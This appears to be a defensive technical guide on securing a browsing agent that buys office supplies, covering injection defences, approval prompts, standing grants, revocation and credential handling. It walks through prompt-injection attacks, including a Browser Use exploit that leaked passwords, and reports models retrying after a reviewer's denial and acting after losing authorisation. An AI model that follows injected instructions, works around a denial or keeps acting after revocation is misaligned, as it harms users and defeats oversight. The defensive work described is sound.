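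Step 2 is a bigger concern for the office. SPIDES lets an agent spend money without asking as long as nothing Untrusted has influenced it. If the model misreads a price per box as a price per sheet and orders far too much paper, SPIDES won't ask for approval, because both figures came from Trusted text. To catch such mistakes, a deployer has to put orders on a list of actions that always need approval.

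### How the three systems compare under attack

To test SPIDES, the researchers built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages. They gave agents 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which required moving data between origins, and set up 56 attacks. Some attacks came from a malicious website, others from a user's post or an advertisement-style frame on a trusted site. The researchers ran each task and attack five times with each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

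The researchers also assumed that the models had no resistance to the attacks. In 50 of the attacks, once the injected instruction reached the main model, the test program replaced the model's chosen actions with the attacker's. In the other six, which planted false data, the researchers used the models' real responses because they could not predict every question an agent would ask.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
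|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 58–96% | about 58–91% | none |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | about 58–93% | 0.22 |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | about 43–68% | none |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% | 1.84 |

The ranges cover the five models. Those marked "about" are averages weighted from the detailed results in *SPIDES*.

SOPGuard's high figure is consistent with its score of 0.00 on its own benchmark, because that benchmark counted only transfers between origins. In one MicroNet attack, a private message contained an instruction to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile on the same site. SOPGuard never requested approval, and the address became public in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped every attempt when the agent tried to press "Save changes". SOPGuard also requested approval unnecessarily in all 25 runs of a task that involved checking a discount against the product's usual price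 on another site, only because the product's name had crossed origins. SPIDES requested approval in only four of those runs.

UCM blocked all 50 attacks that used instructions. The six that used false data succeeded between 43.3% and 63.3% of the time, depending on the model. Six attacks are a small sample, but they confirm the weakness that UCM's designers describe.

SPIDES's effect on ordinary tasks depended on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent using SPIDES completed 86.1% of tasks, compared with about 91% for the undefended agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, it did better than the undefended agent, because the provider's safety filters sometimes blocked requests that contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that content from the main model. SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated cost, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

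The 0% figure needs two qualifications. The first is that the researchers gave SPIDES correct labels for every element, which a real deployer would have to get from the site's owner. A wrong label either leaves data unprotected or causes needless prompts. Unlabelled elements on a trusted site count as Trusted by default, so if someone forgets to label a review box, its text goes straight to the agent.

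A deployer can label a site's untrusted regions without the site owner's help. Nikolić and colleagues covered all untrusted regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit with 15 to 30 patterns per site, and on GitLab they inserted the labels through a proxy. They also had a model infer the patterns from pages with the text removed. The model found every untrusted group of elements on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. For Supplier A, the deployer can instead hide everything by default except the product name, price, stock level and controls, so that the agent receives a placeholder if the shop adds a new kind of content.

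Second, SPIDES sent suspicious actions to an approver and relied on that person to block the attacks. The researchers simulated an approver who made no mistakes, approving every request in the harmless tasks and rejecting every request that an attacker had influenced.

### What frequent prompts do to the person

At 40 tasks a day, SPIDES would produce about 74 prompts and SOPGuard about nine, based on their averages of 1.84 and 0.22 approvals per task. Part of that difference comes from checks that SOPGuard never makes. When the researchers required all the systems to ask for approval wherever it was needed for SPIDES's guarantees, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on every model with up to eight approvals per task.

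At 74 prompts a day, the manager gets nearly 1,500 over 20 working days and has to notice if one of them comes from an attack. None of the published tests of SOPGuard, UCM or SPIDES measured whether real people can do this.

A deployer cannot tell from the approval log whether a manager reads requests before approving them. Most requests deserve approval, so a careful manager and one who clicks "Approve" without reading will both approve nearly all of them.

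If the manager wrongly approves one hostile request in ten, an attack that needs one approval succeeds 10% of the time. An attack that needs two succeeds 1% of the time, provided the manager judges each request independently. But a manager who has stopped reading the requests will approve both, so a second prompt for the same action adds little.

Asking for approval less often is more useful. The host program can let the agent fill the shopping basket freely and ask once, when the agent tries to place the order, because that prompt will show everything in the basket. The program should refuse actions the job never requires, such as changing the account's password, without asking. A standing grant can cover small routine orders.

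### What the prompt should show

The host program has to write the prompt from the request that it is holding, not from the model's account of it. A hijacked model could describe the toner order as "your usual restock". The prompt should name the exact site, the action, the content and the amount:

```text
Place an order at www.supplier-a.example?

40 x Toner cartridge, black      $2,360.00
 1 x Heavy-duty stapler             $14.50
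Total, including delivery        $2,374.50

Deliver to: 12 Mill Lane (usual address)
The agent read a customer review before this order.

[Reject]    [Approve order for $2,374.50]
This request expires in 2 minutes.
```

If an order request contains only a basket number, the host program itself reads the products, quantities, total and delivery address from Supplier A's checkout page. It refuses the order if it cannot find them all.

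The line about the review uses information-flow labels to help the manager decide. It is worth including only if the agent usually works with reviews hidden, because a manager who saw the line on every order would learn to skip it.

When a write contains text, such as a message or comment, the approval prompt should show all of it. Otherwise an agent could put an invoice number below the visible part of a long message. The host program should also mark invisible characters and long blank gaps. SOPGuard's pop-up, as Wang and colleagues describe it, names the origin the data comes from and the origin it would go to. Someone who sees only those two names cannot tell whether the agent is about to paste a product name or a card number.

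The approval prompt has to appear where the agent cannot click. If the host program draws it inside the web page, a hijacked agent may press "Approve" itself, and a malicious page can display a convincing copy. A window outside the controlled browser avoids both problems, as does an app on the manager's phone that the agent cannot use.

### Binding the answer to the request

An approval applies to one request. Without that limit, an agent could get approval for two boxes of paper, change the basket and use the same approval for forty toner cartridges. The host program can prevent this by computing a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request or order changes:

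```python
def hold(request, facts):
    # The host program reads the facts: site, action, items,
    # total and delivery address. The model supplies none of them.
    return {
        "id": secrets.token_urlsafe(16),
        "digest": digest(request, facts),
        "expires": time.time() + 120,
        "used": False,
    }

def may_release(pending, answer, request, read_facts):
    if answer.id != pending["id"] or answer.choice != "approve":
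        return False
    if pending["used"] or time.time() > pending["expires"]:
        return False
    pending["used"] = True
    return digest(request, read_facts()) == pending["digest"]
```

The digest covers the method, the full address, the request body and the facts in the prompt. When the manager approves, `read_facts()` reads the basket and total from Supplier A again. If the price has since risen from $14.50 to $15.20, the digests differ, so the host program cancels the order and shows a new prompt with the new price.

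The browser should pause the original request and send that same request once a person approves it. If the agent had to click the button again, a script on the page could send a different request. The shop might still change a price in the moment between the second reading of the price and the order. Only the shop can guard against this, by rejecting an order whose total differs from the one the buyer accepted.

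The two-minute limit is a compromise, since a longer one would be more convenient, but prices, stock and login sessions may change while the request waits. If nobody answers in time, the host program treats the request as refused. The agent can leave the items in the basket and try again when the manager is back, with a new request and a new prompt.

The host program also has to handle what the agent does after a reviewer denies an action. OpenAI tested this by starting models just after such a denial. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra never did. A deployer may be using a less compliant model, or one controlled by an injection. After a denial, the host program should therefore refuse the same kind of action for the rest of the task, because an agent that can keep asking may eventually be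 approved by mistake.

### Approval rules for the office-supplies agent

The ordering agent has a fixed job on one site, so a list of actions can provide most of the protection. The deployer also masks customer reviews on Supplier A's pages.

| Write at Supplier A | Rule |
|---|---|
| Add or remove a basket item | Allow, because the order prompt lists the whole basket |
| Place an order | Ask every time, unless a standing grant covers it |
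| Change the delivery address | Refuse; the manager does this by hand |
| Post a review or send a message | Refuse |
| Any write not listed here | Refuse and report it to the deployer |

If the office places two orders a day, the manager gets only two prompts and has time to read each one, so forty toner cartridges for $2,360 stand out from the usual paper and pens. The manager never gets a prompt for the injected address change, so they cannot approve it by mistake.

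A subtler injection might make the agent order three toner cartridges when the office needs two. The approval prompt would show the correct site, a familiar product and a believable total, so a busy manager would probably approve it. The office could return the extra cartridge or use it later.

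## Granting standing permission and revoking it

Approval works only when someone is there to give it. If the ordering agent checks the supply cupboard at six on Monday morning and tries to buy paper, its approval request expires after two minutes and the order fails. A standing grant, which is a recorded permission for a class of actions, lets scheduled work like this go ahead. It also spares the manager prompts for purchases they would approve every time.

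The risk of standing permission is that nobody checks each action before it happens. An attacker who takes control of the agent through an injection can do everything the grant allows for as long as it lasts. Permissions also tend to accumulate. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, describes a user who starts by giving an agent very few permissions, tires of its requests, and eventually grants so many that the agent drains the bank account. The draft calls this authority creep. A deployer can limit the damage by keeping each grant narrow enough that the office could withstand the misuse of everything it permits.

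### What a grant records

The host program uses the grant to decide whether an agent may act, and the manager uses it later to find out who allowed the action. x1agent's *Permission grants*, documentation for a platform that runs agents, describes a database row that serves both purposes. The row contains a permanent record of who granted the permission, when, for what and why, along with a separate part that records whether the grant is still valid. A grant can cover one call, one session or an indefinite period, and revoking it adds a date without deleting the row.

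x1agent puts no rate limits on its grants, on the principle that those belong on the tools, and its standing grants have no expiry date. An agent that spends money needs both, so the office's record includes them:

```json
{
  "id": "grant-017",
  "holder": "ordering-agent",
  "site": "https://www.supplier-a.example",
  "action": "PlaceOrder",
  "limits": {
    "max_total_usd": "50.00",
    "max_orders": 4,
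    "window_days": 31
  },
  "conditions": {
    "products": ["paper", "pens"],
    "deliver_to": "12 Mill Lane",
    "repeat_delivery": false
  },
  "granted_by": "office-manager",
  "granted_at": "2026-10-01T09:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-31T17:00:00Z",
  "revoked_at": null,
  "reason": "Weekly restocking before the office opens"
}
```

Four orders of up to $50 each come to at most $200 a month and $600 before the grant expires. Toner is not on the list because one cartridge costs $59, so every toner order still goes to the manager.

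A standing permission to place orders needs a limit on the number of orders as well as on the price of each. With only a $50 limit per order, a hijacked agent could place fifty $49 orders and spend $2,450, which is more than the forty toner cartridges would have cost.

If the host program restarted its count of orders on the first of each month, the agent could place four orders on October 31 and four more on November 1. A rolling 31-day window prevents this and keeps every calendar month within $200. With a 30-day window, October's total could exceed $200, because orders from October 1 would drop out in time for four more on October 31.

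An order can also cost more than its total if the shop offers weekly repeat delivery. One $45 purchase would count as a single order but charge the card every week, so the record rules out repeat delivery. Santos-Grueiro (2026) found in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that such gaps are common. He collected 17 security advisories from three deployed agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, an approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after the facts behind it had changed, for example after someone rewrote the approved script.

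Santos-Grueiro accepts a standing rule such as "Allow Always" only if the system derives a separate permission for each exact action from a recorded scope that covers the action's full input. For the office, the host program therefore compares every field of the order with the grant and asks the manager about any field the grant does not mention, such as a new gift-wrapping option.

A single grant also has to cover the whole order. Suppose one grant allows orders of up to $50 to either of two offices, and another allows orders of up to $300 to only one of them, Mill Lane. If the host program checked the amount against the second grant and the address against the first, it would pass a $280 order to the other office, which the manager never agreed to.

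The check and the count have to happen together:

```python
def use_grant(grant_id, order, now):
    with db.transaction():
        grant = db.lock(grant_id)            # other requests wait here
        recent = db.count_uses(grant_id, since=now - timedelta(days=31))
        allowed = (grant.revoked_at is None
                   and now < grant.expires_at
                   and grant.covers(order)   # every field of the order
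                   and recent < grant.max_orders)
        if allowed:
            db.record_use(grant_id, order, now)
        return allowed
```

Without the lock, two orders arriving at the same moment could both go through when only one use is left. If the function returns false, the host program asks the manager for approval as usual. If the connection drops after the host program has sent the order, the order still counts as a use until Supplier A's order history shows that it never arrived.

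Only a person may create or change a grant. In x1agent's design, an agent can request one, which opens a dialog in the user's browser, but only a logged-in user can write to the grant table. Similarly, in Grida the model may request to use a recorded grant but cannot create or widen one.

### How AC4A checks a request against its grants

The office's grant covers one action on one site. An agent with many permissions needs a general way to check whether they together cover what it is trying to do. *AC4A* treats every permission as a pair of a resource and an action. Resources form a hierarchy, so in a calendar, `Year(2026)::Month(June)` includes every day in June 2026. Each application defines its own actions, typically read, write and create, and permission for one never counts as permission for another.

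The application also supplies two functions. One takes a call with its arguments and returns the permissions that the call needs. The other takes a needed resource and a granted one, and returns whatever part of the need the grant leaves uncovered. For each action that a call needs, AC4A then works as follows:

1. It starts with everything the call needs.
2. It takes the first grant for the same action and subtracts what that grant covers.
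3. It repeats the subtraction with the next grant, using only what is left.
4. If nothing is left, the need is met. If AC4A runs out of grants and something is left, it refuses the call.

Suppose an agent tries to read the office calendar from June 29 to July 1, 2026. It has permission to read June and to create events in July.

| Step | Still needed |
|---|---|
| Start | Read June 29, June 30 and July 1 |
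| Subtract "read June 2026" | Read July 1 |
| Ignore "create July 2026", a different action | Read July 1 |
| No grants left | July 1 remains, so refuse |

The dashboard shows the user which part of the request was not covered, so they can grant read access for July 1 alone, and the retry succeeds. Combining grants is safe here, unlike in the $280 order, because each requested day has a grant that fully covers it.

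The subtraction must never leave too little, though leaving too much only causes an unnecessary refusal. *AC4A*'s safety condition is weaker. It requires only that the subtraction function return nothing outside the original need, so a function that always returned an empty set would satisfy it and allow every call. *AC4A* also cannot check the function that lists what a call needs. If that function lists only January for a call that reads into mid-February, the agent can read the extra weeks.

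On web pages, AC4A runs this check on every element listed in its configuration file, and again whenever the page's content or the agent's permissions change. The file can specify that AC4A identify a resource from the page itself. In Outlook's calendar, for example, AC4A reads the date from the event form, so saving an event on June 29 requires write permission for that day. Elements not listed in the file stay visible, so a new button on the site starts out unprotected. A keyboard shortcut might also trigger an action whose button AC4A has hidden, so it still helps to check outgoing requests.

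*AC4A* demonstrates its permissions through case studies. In a tic-tac-toe game, an agent with no permissions could not see past games. With read permission it could see them but not delete them, and with write permission it could do both. A longer example used Outlook, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Permission to read the June calendar did not let the agent read July or add an event on June 29. The agent could search for flights but could not book flight DL 1847 until the user granted permission for that flight, and it needed another permission to read the credit card. The same permissions worked for agents that used the applications' APIs and for agents that used a browser.

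This shows that one set of permissions can govern both kinds of agent. But the researchers created the permissions by hand and triggered the forbidden requests on purpose, so the examples don't show how often AC4A would interfere with ordinary work.

The office could not write its grant in the current version of AC4A. A rule such as "check out if the total is under $200" would need its own entry in the resource hierarchy, because permissions cannot yet contain comparisons. Permissions also last until someone removes them. If a user lets the agent write to a calendar date so that it can move one meeting, the agent can later delete a different meeting on that date.

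### Site permissions in Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has a simpler design. As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* described three modes:

- **Manually approve.** Depending on the side panel in use, Claude either asks before each action or first proposes a plan listing the websites it will use. After the user approves a plan, Claude works within it and asks before going to other sites.
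- **Automatically approve.** Claude reviews each action for signs of data theft or prompt injection, blocks those it considers unsafe, and sometimes asks the user. If it keeps running into blocks, it returns to asking at each step. This is the default in the newer Cowork side panel.
- **Skip all approvals.** Claude does not pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

The user can also grant standing permission for a single website by choosing "Always allow actions on this site". Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. The settings page lists the approved sites and shows the permission history, and the user can revoke each site's permission there. On company plans, administrators can add allowlists and blocklists.

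| Field | "Always allow" in Claude in Chrome | The office's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One website | One origin |
| Actions | Everything except protected and prohibited actions | Placing an order |
| Amount and count | No limit described | $50 an order, four in 31 days |
| Expiry | None described | December 31 |

The broad permission is easy to understand and takes one click to grant, which suits people who use an assistant on a few familiar sites. Anthropic recommends it only for sites the user trusts completely, because Claude may do something unintended anywhere on the site. However, an attacker can still post a malicious review on a trustworthy site.

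A separate list prohibits some actions, including purchases, account creation and permanent deletions, even if the user has permitted them. The office therefore cannot use Claude in Chrome to place its orders. The list also forbids following instructions in emails or web content. Code cannot reliably recognise every such instruction, so at least that prohibition probably depends on the model or a classifier.

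### Revoking a grant

By the time the manager revokes a grant, the agent may have used it to queue an order, start a scheduled job or pass a task to another agent. Revocation has to deal with all of these:

1. Set `revoked_at` in the grant record, so that the host program approves nothing more under it.
2. Cancel queued orders, retries and scheduled jobs, and stop any action in progress.
3. Clear stored copies of earlier permission decisions.
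4. Withdraw any permissions that the agent passed to other agents.
5. End the agent's login sessions at the site and revoke its tokens.

The record comes first because an agent with a valid grant could otherwise log in again or put the job back in the queue. The manager should also check for overlapping grants. In AC4A, for example, removing permission to read October has no effect if the agent still has permission to read all of 2026.

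Pressing "Cancel" may not stop an agent's actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevented actions from taking effect during a pause or after a cancellation or timeout.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a task can still have effects after its permission is revoked. A controller receives confirmation that the task has stopped, revokes the token that started it, and sees the local program exit. But a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message from the task, and another worker carries it out. For the office, that message might be an order for paper.

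The remedy is for the component that sends the order to check the permission again immediately before sending it. In a small set of simulated runs by Zhu and Wang, cancelling the task did not stop an action that was already scheduled, and neither did preventing the system from issuing new permissions. The action failed only when the component that would carry it out had also begun refusing the old permission.

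The agent can't replace this check. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated the authorisation rule, then withdrew or changed the authorisation partway through. When nobody told the models, all five usually completed the unauthorised action, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all such actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models tested, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

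In one researcher's coding tests, a publishing service that checked only the version of the target accepted all 12 releases for which the agents had lost permission, while a service that checked permission at the moment of publication accepted none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a test environment instead, which the instructions permitted.

Cached permissions are easy to overlook when revoking access. In x1agent, a helper program loads an agent's permissions into memory at the start of a session. In a design like this, revoking a permission in the database must also update the copy in memory, or the helper will keep accepting it.

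If the host program cannot tell whether an action went through, it should report the result as unknown. Zhu and Wang classify outcomes as stopped, not stopped or indeterminate, and a timeout never counts as stopped.

### Permissions passed to other agents

Suppose the ordering agent hands the purchase of pens to a second agent. Grida gives the second agent only the permissions that it needs and that the first agent may pass on. If the first agent may pass on permission to order pens for up to $20, and the second requests permission to order pens and paper for up to $30, the second may order only pens, for up to $20. By default, Grida does not pass on credentials.

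Every order a helper places should count against the ordering agent's original grant. If an agent allowed four $50 orders a month could give each of three helpers the same allowance, the four agents could spend $800 a month under a grant meant to cap spending at $200.

Bucci and colleagues require each delegation to be separately revocable and its use to be traceable to whoever received it. They argue against banning further delegation, because someone who cannot properly pass a permission to another party may share a password with them or forward their requests, and the log then shows the wrong party. x1agent bans further delegation anyway and makes each agent ask the user for its own grant. For an office with one ordering agent, the ban is simpler, and the agent cannot share passwords if it never receives them.

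When agents do pass permissions on, someone has to decide how far a revocation reaches. *VERA* (2026) shows that revoking everything downstream can cut off an agent that also has permission from elsewhere, while stopping at the boundary of one organisation can miss agents beyond it. Its rule compares the network of grants before and after the change. If G is the network, e is the revoked link, and reach(G) is the set of agents with a chain of grants from someone entitled to give them, the agents that lose permission are

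reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

For example, the manager authorises the ordering agent and a reporting agent, and each authorises the same price checker. If the manager revokes the ordering agent's permission, the price checker can still work for the reporting agent but must stop any work that depended only on the ordering agent. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a shared agent can continue a task only after the system confirms that another valid permission covers it.

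A revocation message may also fail to arrive. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes giving helper agents credentials that remain valid only while the parent agent regularly proves it is still running. If the parent stops or loses its connection, the helpers lose their authority after a limited delay, with no message required.

### The revocable forwarder

Programmers can also make each delegation revocable by placing a small piece of code between the recipient and the thing it may use. In a capability system, a reference to an object also conveys permission to use that object. Whoever holds a direct reference to the order function can call it at any time, and its owner has no way to take that reference back. The owner can instead hand out a forwarder and keep the switch that turns it off:

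```python
def make_revocable(place_order):
    active = True

    def forward(order):
        if not active:
            raise PermissionError("This permission has been revoked")
        return place_order(order)

    def revoke():
        nonlocal active
        active = False

    return forward, revoke
```

The host program exposes `forward` to the second agent as a tool and keeps `revoke` for itself. After the host program calls `revoke`, the second agent still has its tool, but every order it places fails. The ordering agent is unaffected because it uses a different forwarder. If the second agent passes its permission to a third agent, the host program builds a new forwarder around the existing one. It can then switch off the outer forwarder to stop only the third agent, or the inner one to stop both.

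The forwarder works only if the recipient has no other route to the order function. It must not return anything that gives direct access, such as the site's session cookie. An agent that can run Python in the same process could inspect the forwarder and extract the order function, so the forwarder has to run in the host program. An order that passed the check just before revocation will still go through.

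### Revoking sessions and tokens

The ordering agent uses a browser session, so the manager or host program has to end that session at Supplier A. Deleting the cookie from the agent's browser may not be enough, because the shop may still accept a copy stored elsewhere. A "log out of all devices" button normally ends every session on the shop's server, including any the manager has open.

Some sites instead let programs in through OAuth, a standard under which a site issues tokens to a program so that it does not need the user's password. The program sends an access token with each request and uses a refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a program can cancel either kind of token. The program sends the token in a POST request to the site's revocation address, over an encrypted connection.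 The server checks that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it.

The host program should revoke the refresh token. Every server that follows the standard must support revoking refresh tokens, and if it can also revoke access tokens, it should cancel those issued under the same authorisation. Revoking only an access token may leave the refresh token valid, and the program could then use it to get a new access token.

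When a host program asks the server to revoke a token, a status of 200 means either that the server revoked the token or that the token was already invalid, so a program that submits a mistyped token also gets a 200. After a 503, the program must assume the token still works and try again later.

How quickly a revoked access token stops working depends on its design. Some tokens are only references, and the service that receives one checks it with the authorisation server each time, so revocation takes effect at the next request. Other tokens contain all the information the service needs, so it accepts them without contacting that server. Unless the authorisation server has another way to notify the service of the revocation, such a token works until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short lifetimes as one way to limit this delay.

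### How long revocation takes

The number of actions that can get through after revocation is at most the rate of writes multiplied by the delay. At four writes a minute, the agent acts every 15 seconds:

| How the system checks permission | Longest delay | Further writes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the grant before every write | None | Only those already sent |
| Keeps each decision for 60 seconds | 1 minute | 4 |
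| Accepts a 15-minute token without checking | 15 minutes | 60 |

These are worst cases. If the manager revokes the grant at a random moment, the cached decision has 30 seconds left on average, which allows about two more writes. The 15-minute token allows about 30 more writes on average.

The limits in the grant reduce the damage even when revocation is slow. If the host program checks the count before every order, a hijacked agent can place only what remains of its four allowed orders, however long the cached permission lasts. If the agent uses a token directly at the shop and nothing else checks its orders, it could place 60 orders of $50, which would cost $3,000. The deployer should therefore look up both the revocation status and the count for every order, since caching saves very little on an action that happens a few times a week.

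### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation prevents later actions but does not cancel an order that Supplier A has accepted or retrieve an invoice that someone has received. Zhu and Wang treat any reversal as a separate task with its own authorisation. An agent that has just lost permission to change the account should not cancel its own orders, so the manager cancels them by hand.

Some changes an agent makes stay in effect after it loses access. Repeat deliveries continue, a changed address affects the next order, and a newly connected app keeps its own access. After a suspected hijacking, the manager should check the order history, delivery addresses, subscriptions, connected apps and user list at Supplier A.

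### When a standing grant is worth having

The office's grant makes sense for the Monday paper order, because nobody is there to approve it, but it does little to reduce prompts during the day. If the office places two orders on each of 20 working days, a grant for four orders still leaves 36 for the manager to approve. If the grant covered all 40, a hijacked agent could spend up to $2,000 a month unseen, instead of $200. Combining each day's purchases into one order would halve the prompts without that risk.

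A standing grant suits actions that are frequent, small and easy to reverse, and whose limits the host program can check as numbers or exact values. An order for paper qualifies because the office can return it, but a message to a supplier needs fresh approval because code cannot reliably judge whether its wording is harmless. Fresh approval is also better for rare or expensive actions and for any new recipient or address. The host program can report each order placed under the grant to the manager, who may be able to cancel a wrong one before it ships.

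The agent places one order every Monday, so the rolling limit sends every fifth order to the manager for approval. That request expires at six in the morning, and the agent tries again when the office opens. The manager may find this annoying, but it gives them a regular look at an order that otherwise goes through without them.

Grants that nobody uses should end sooner than the rest, since they carry risk without saving any work. *Controlling Access to Powerful Web Platform Features*, a Chromium design document by dominickn, suggests exploring whether a browser could forget a site's permissions if the user has not visited for a set number of weeks. But it notes that some permissions, such as notifications, are useful because the user does not have to open the site. An office grant for the yearly purchase of wall calendars would have a similar problem because it goes unused for most of the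 year, so it should have a fixed date range instead.

Temporary permissions can end even before the task does. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs one extra file for part of its task. The system grants access to the file when the agent reaches that part and withdraws it when the part is finished. The ordering agent could similarly get permission to edit a saved shopping list only while it is updating it.

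For the Monday order, the host program could end the grant after 45 days without use, and on December 31 at the latest. Before the manager renews it, the host program should show how often the agent used it and the most it spent on one order. If the agent placed only two orders in three months, neither above $30, a new grant could allow one order a month of up to $30. The manager has to create that grant deliberately, because a grant that renews automatically has no real expiry date.

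## Keeping passwords and tokens outside the model

If the ordering agent knows the office's password for Supplier A, ending its session achieves little, because the agent, or anyone who has extracted the password from it, can log in again. The host program therefore has to log the agent in without giving the model the password or any access tokens.

### How a secret leaks

The easiest mistake is to write the password into the task, which puts it in the model's context. The host program then sends it to the model's provider at every step, and an attacker only needs an injected instruction to request it. Mudryi and colleagues give the example of planted text instructing an agent to open an attacker's login page and enter the agent's stored password.

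A secret can also reach the model as an image. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and Anthropic warns that anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. This can expose one-time codes, because the boxes for them often show the digits instead of the dots usually shown for passwords.

Logs can also expose secrets, and they are easier to overlook. Mudryi and colleagues describe an agent filling in a card number on a banking site just before a screenshot is taken and saved. Every engineer with access to the monitoring dashboard can open that screenshot. Playwright MCP, a Microsoft tool that gives agents a browser, had a less serious problem. It replaced secrets in its responses to the model but left them in console logs until a release in late June 2026, according to Bug0's *Playwright MCP and CLI now redact secrets from console logs*. Cloudflare offers recordings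 of remote browser sessions that include keyboard events, so a deployer should check whether they capture passwords typed by hand.

The last way a password can leak is through a form on the wrong site. Hiding the password from the model does not prevent this, because the host program may still enter it on whatever site the model selects.

### The theft from Browser Use

Version 0.1.44 of Browser Use let a deployer give each secret a name, such as `x_password`. The model received only the name. When it used that name as a placeholder in an action, the host program substituted the real value before carrying the action out. Mudryi and colleagues built a working exploit against this design:

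1. The user asks the agent to read the issues in a GitHub project.
2. One issue contains text laid out like the agent's own prompt. It replaces the task with a new one, which is to visit the researchers' site and submit every placeholder there, joined by `&` signs.
3. The model follows the instruction and writes the placeholders into its next action.
4. The host program swaps in the real user name and password and sends them to the site.

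The model never saw the password, but the substitution did not check where the value was going. Mudryi and colleagues rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10, and it had no CVE number. Version 0.1.45 fixed the separate mistake in comparing host names, but they report no fix for this flaw.

Later versions let deployers tie a secret to a site. The documentation for this method, Browser Use's *Sensitive Data*, still lists secrets that work on every website as the first option. It advises turning off screenshots and, where possible, using saved login cookies instead of passwords. Aikido (2025), a security company, reported another way around the domain restriction in versions 0.2.1 to 0.2.7, which was fixed in 0.3.0. It also reported that versions 0.7.8 to 0.11.0 did not filter the action history sent to the model, so real passwords could appear there.

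According to Browser Use's *Sensitive data*, a redesigned version replaces placeholders with a call the model makes, `type_secret('password')`. The program then checks the address of the frame that would receive the keystrokes, using the address reported by the browser rather than by the page's scripts. If it cannot identify that frame, it does not type a secret that belongs to a particular site. It also removes known secrets from the text it returns to the model, even if they are reversed or encoded in base64.

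This blocks the original route if the deployer attaches a site to every secret. But the model can also write code that runs in the same process as the secrets and can read them. Screenshots are not redacted, and according to the documentation, the feature is not a sandbox.

### Five ways to log in

| Method | What the model receives | What an attacker who controls the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
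| The user logs in by hand | Nothing from the login, if captures stop | Use the account, or lead the user to a fake login page |
| Saved browser session | Pages from the logged-in account | Use the account; copy the cookies if the agent can read files or run code |
| Placeholder replaced by the host program | The secret's name | Use the account; have the secret typed into the wrong box or site if the checks are weak |
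| Password manager | The name of the login, and whether it worked | Use the account; ask the user for other logins |
| Proxy that adds a token | Responses to its requests | Make any request that the proxy and the token permit |

In every row, the attacker can still use the account. The methods differ in what else they expose and how much work they create for people.

Logging in by hand requires no stored password. In Chrome, the user clicks "Take over task", logs in and then gives the task back. The user has to be present, though. A hijacked agent can also choose the page where it asks for help, so the user should check the address before typing.

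With a saved session, the deployer logs in once and the host program loads the resulting cookies into a clean browser. This also gets past login pages that block automated browsers. Until the site ends the session, the cookie file gives nearly the same access as a password, so it has to be stored where the agent cannot read it.

Placeholders work unattended, but tying a secret to a site does not always protect it. If the deployer ties the password to all of `supplier-a.example`, a hijacked model could enter the placeholder in the review box on a product page, and the host program would type the real password into a review that may become public. If the password is tied only to `https://login.supplier-a.example`, the host program will not fill it in on the product page.

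Some products limit what the agent can read after the secret has been typed. Browserless's *Loading secrets in BAP* describes a function that fetches a password from the password manager 1Password and fills it inside a remote browser, after checking the site against a list. For the rest of the session, the browser returns no screenshots, page text or cookies. This prevents anyone from reading the password back, but a browsing agent can no longer see the page either, so the method suits a fixed script written with the location of every button.

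### 1Password for Claude, step by step

1Password first worked with Browserbase, which runs browsers on its own servers, to build a login method for agents. Nancy Wang announced it in October 2025 in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*. The user approved each request on their own device, and the password travelled through an encrypted channel to a 1Password extension in the remote browser.

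1Password for Claude brings the idea to the user's own Mac. Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, announced it in July, and Anthropic offers it as a beta to paying customers. Before first use, the 1Password app checks the Claude app's digital signature and publisher, and the user confirms the pairing. A login then proceeds as follows, according to the security description that 1Password publishes:

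1. **Request.** Claude says which site it needs to sign in to and can add a short reason. 1Password treats all of this as an unverified claim and uses it only to find matching logins and to fill in the prompt.
2. **Display.** The 1Password desktop app shows the request and preselects a matching login. The user can pick a different one, add others or refuse.
3. **Approval.** The user confirms, normally with a fingerprint. The app releases the chosen logins to that one agent session.
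4. **Pause.** Claude stops reading the page until 1Password reports a result.
5. **Filling and submission.** The 1Password browser extension fills the login only if the page matches a website saved with it. It submits the form at once and verifies that the submission happened.
6. **Check.** If the submission failed, the extension clears every value it filled in before Claude looks at the page again. Cohen and Culea add that 1Password checks that no secrets were left exposed on the page.
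7. **End of access.** The extension keeps the approved logins encrypted in memory. It deletes them when Claude reports that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at most.

Claude receives the login's title, user name and saved websites, and is told whether each step succeeded. While Claude controls a tab, the 1Password extension removes its own buttons and suggestions from the page so Claude cannot click on them. 1Password calls this Agentic Mode.

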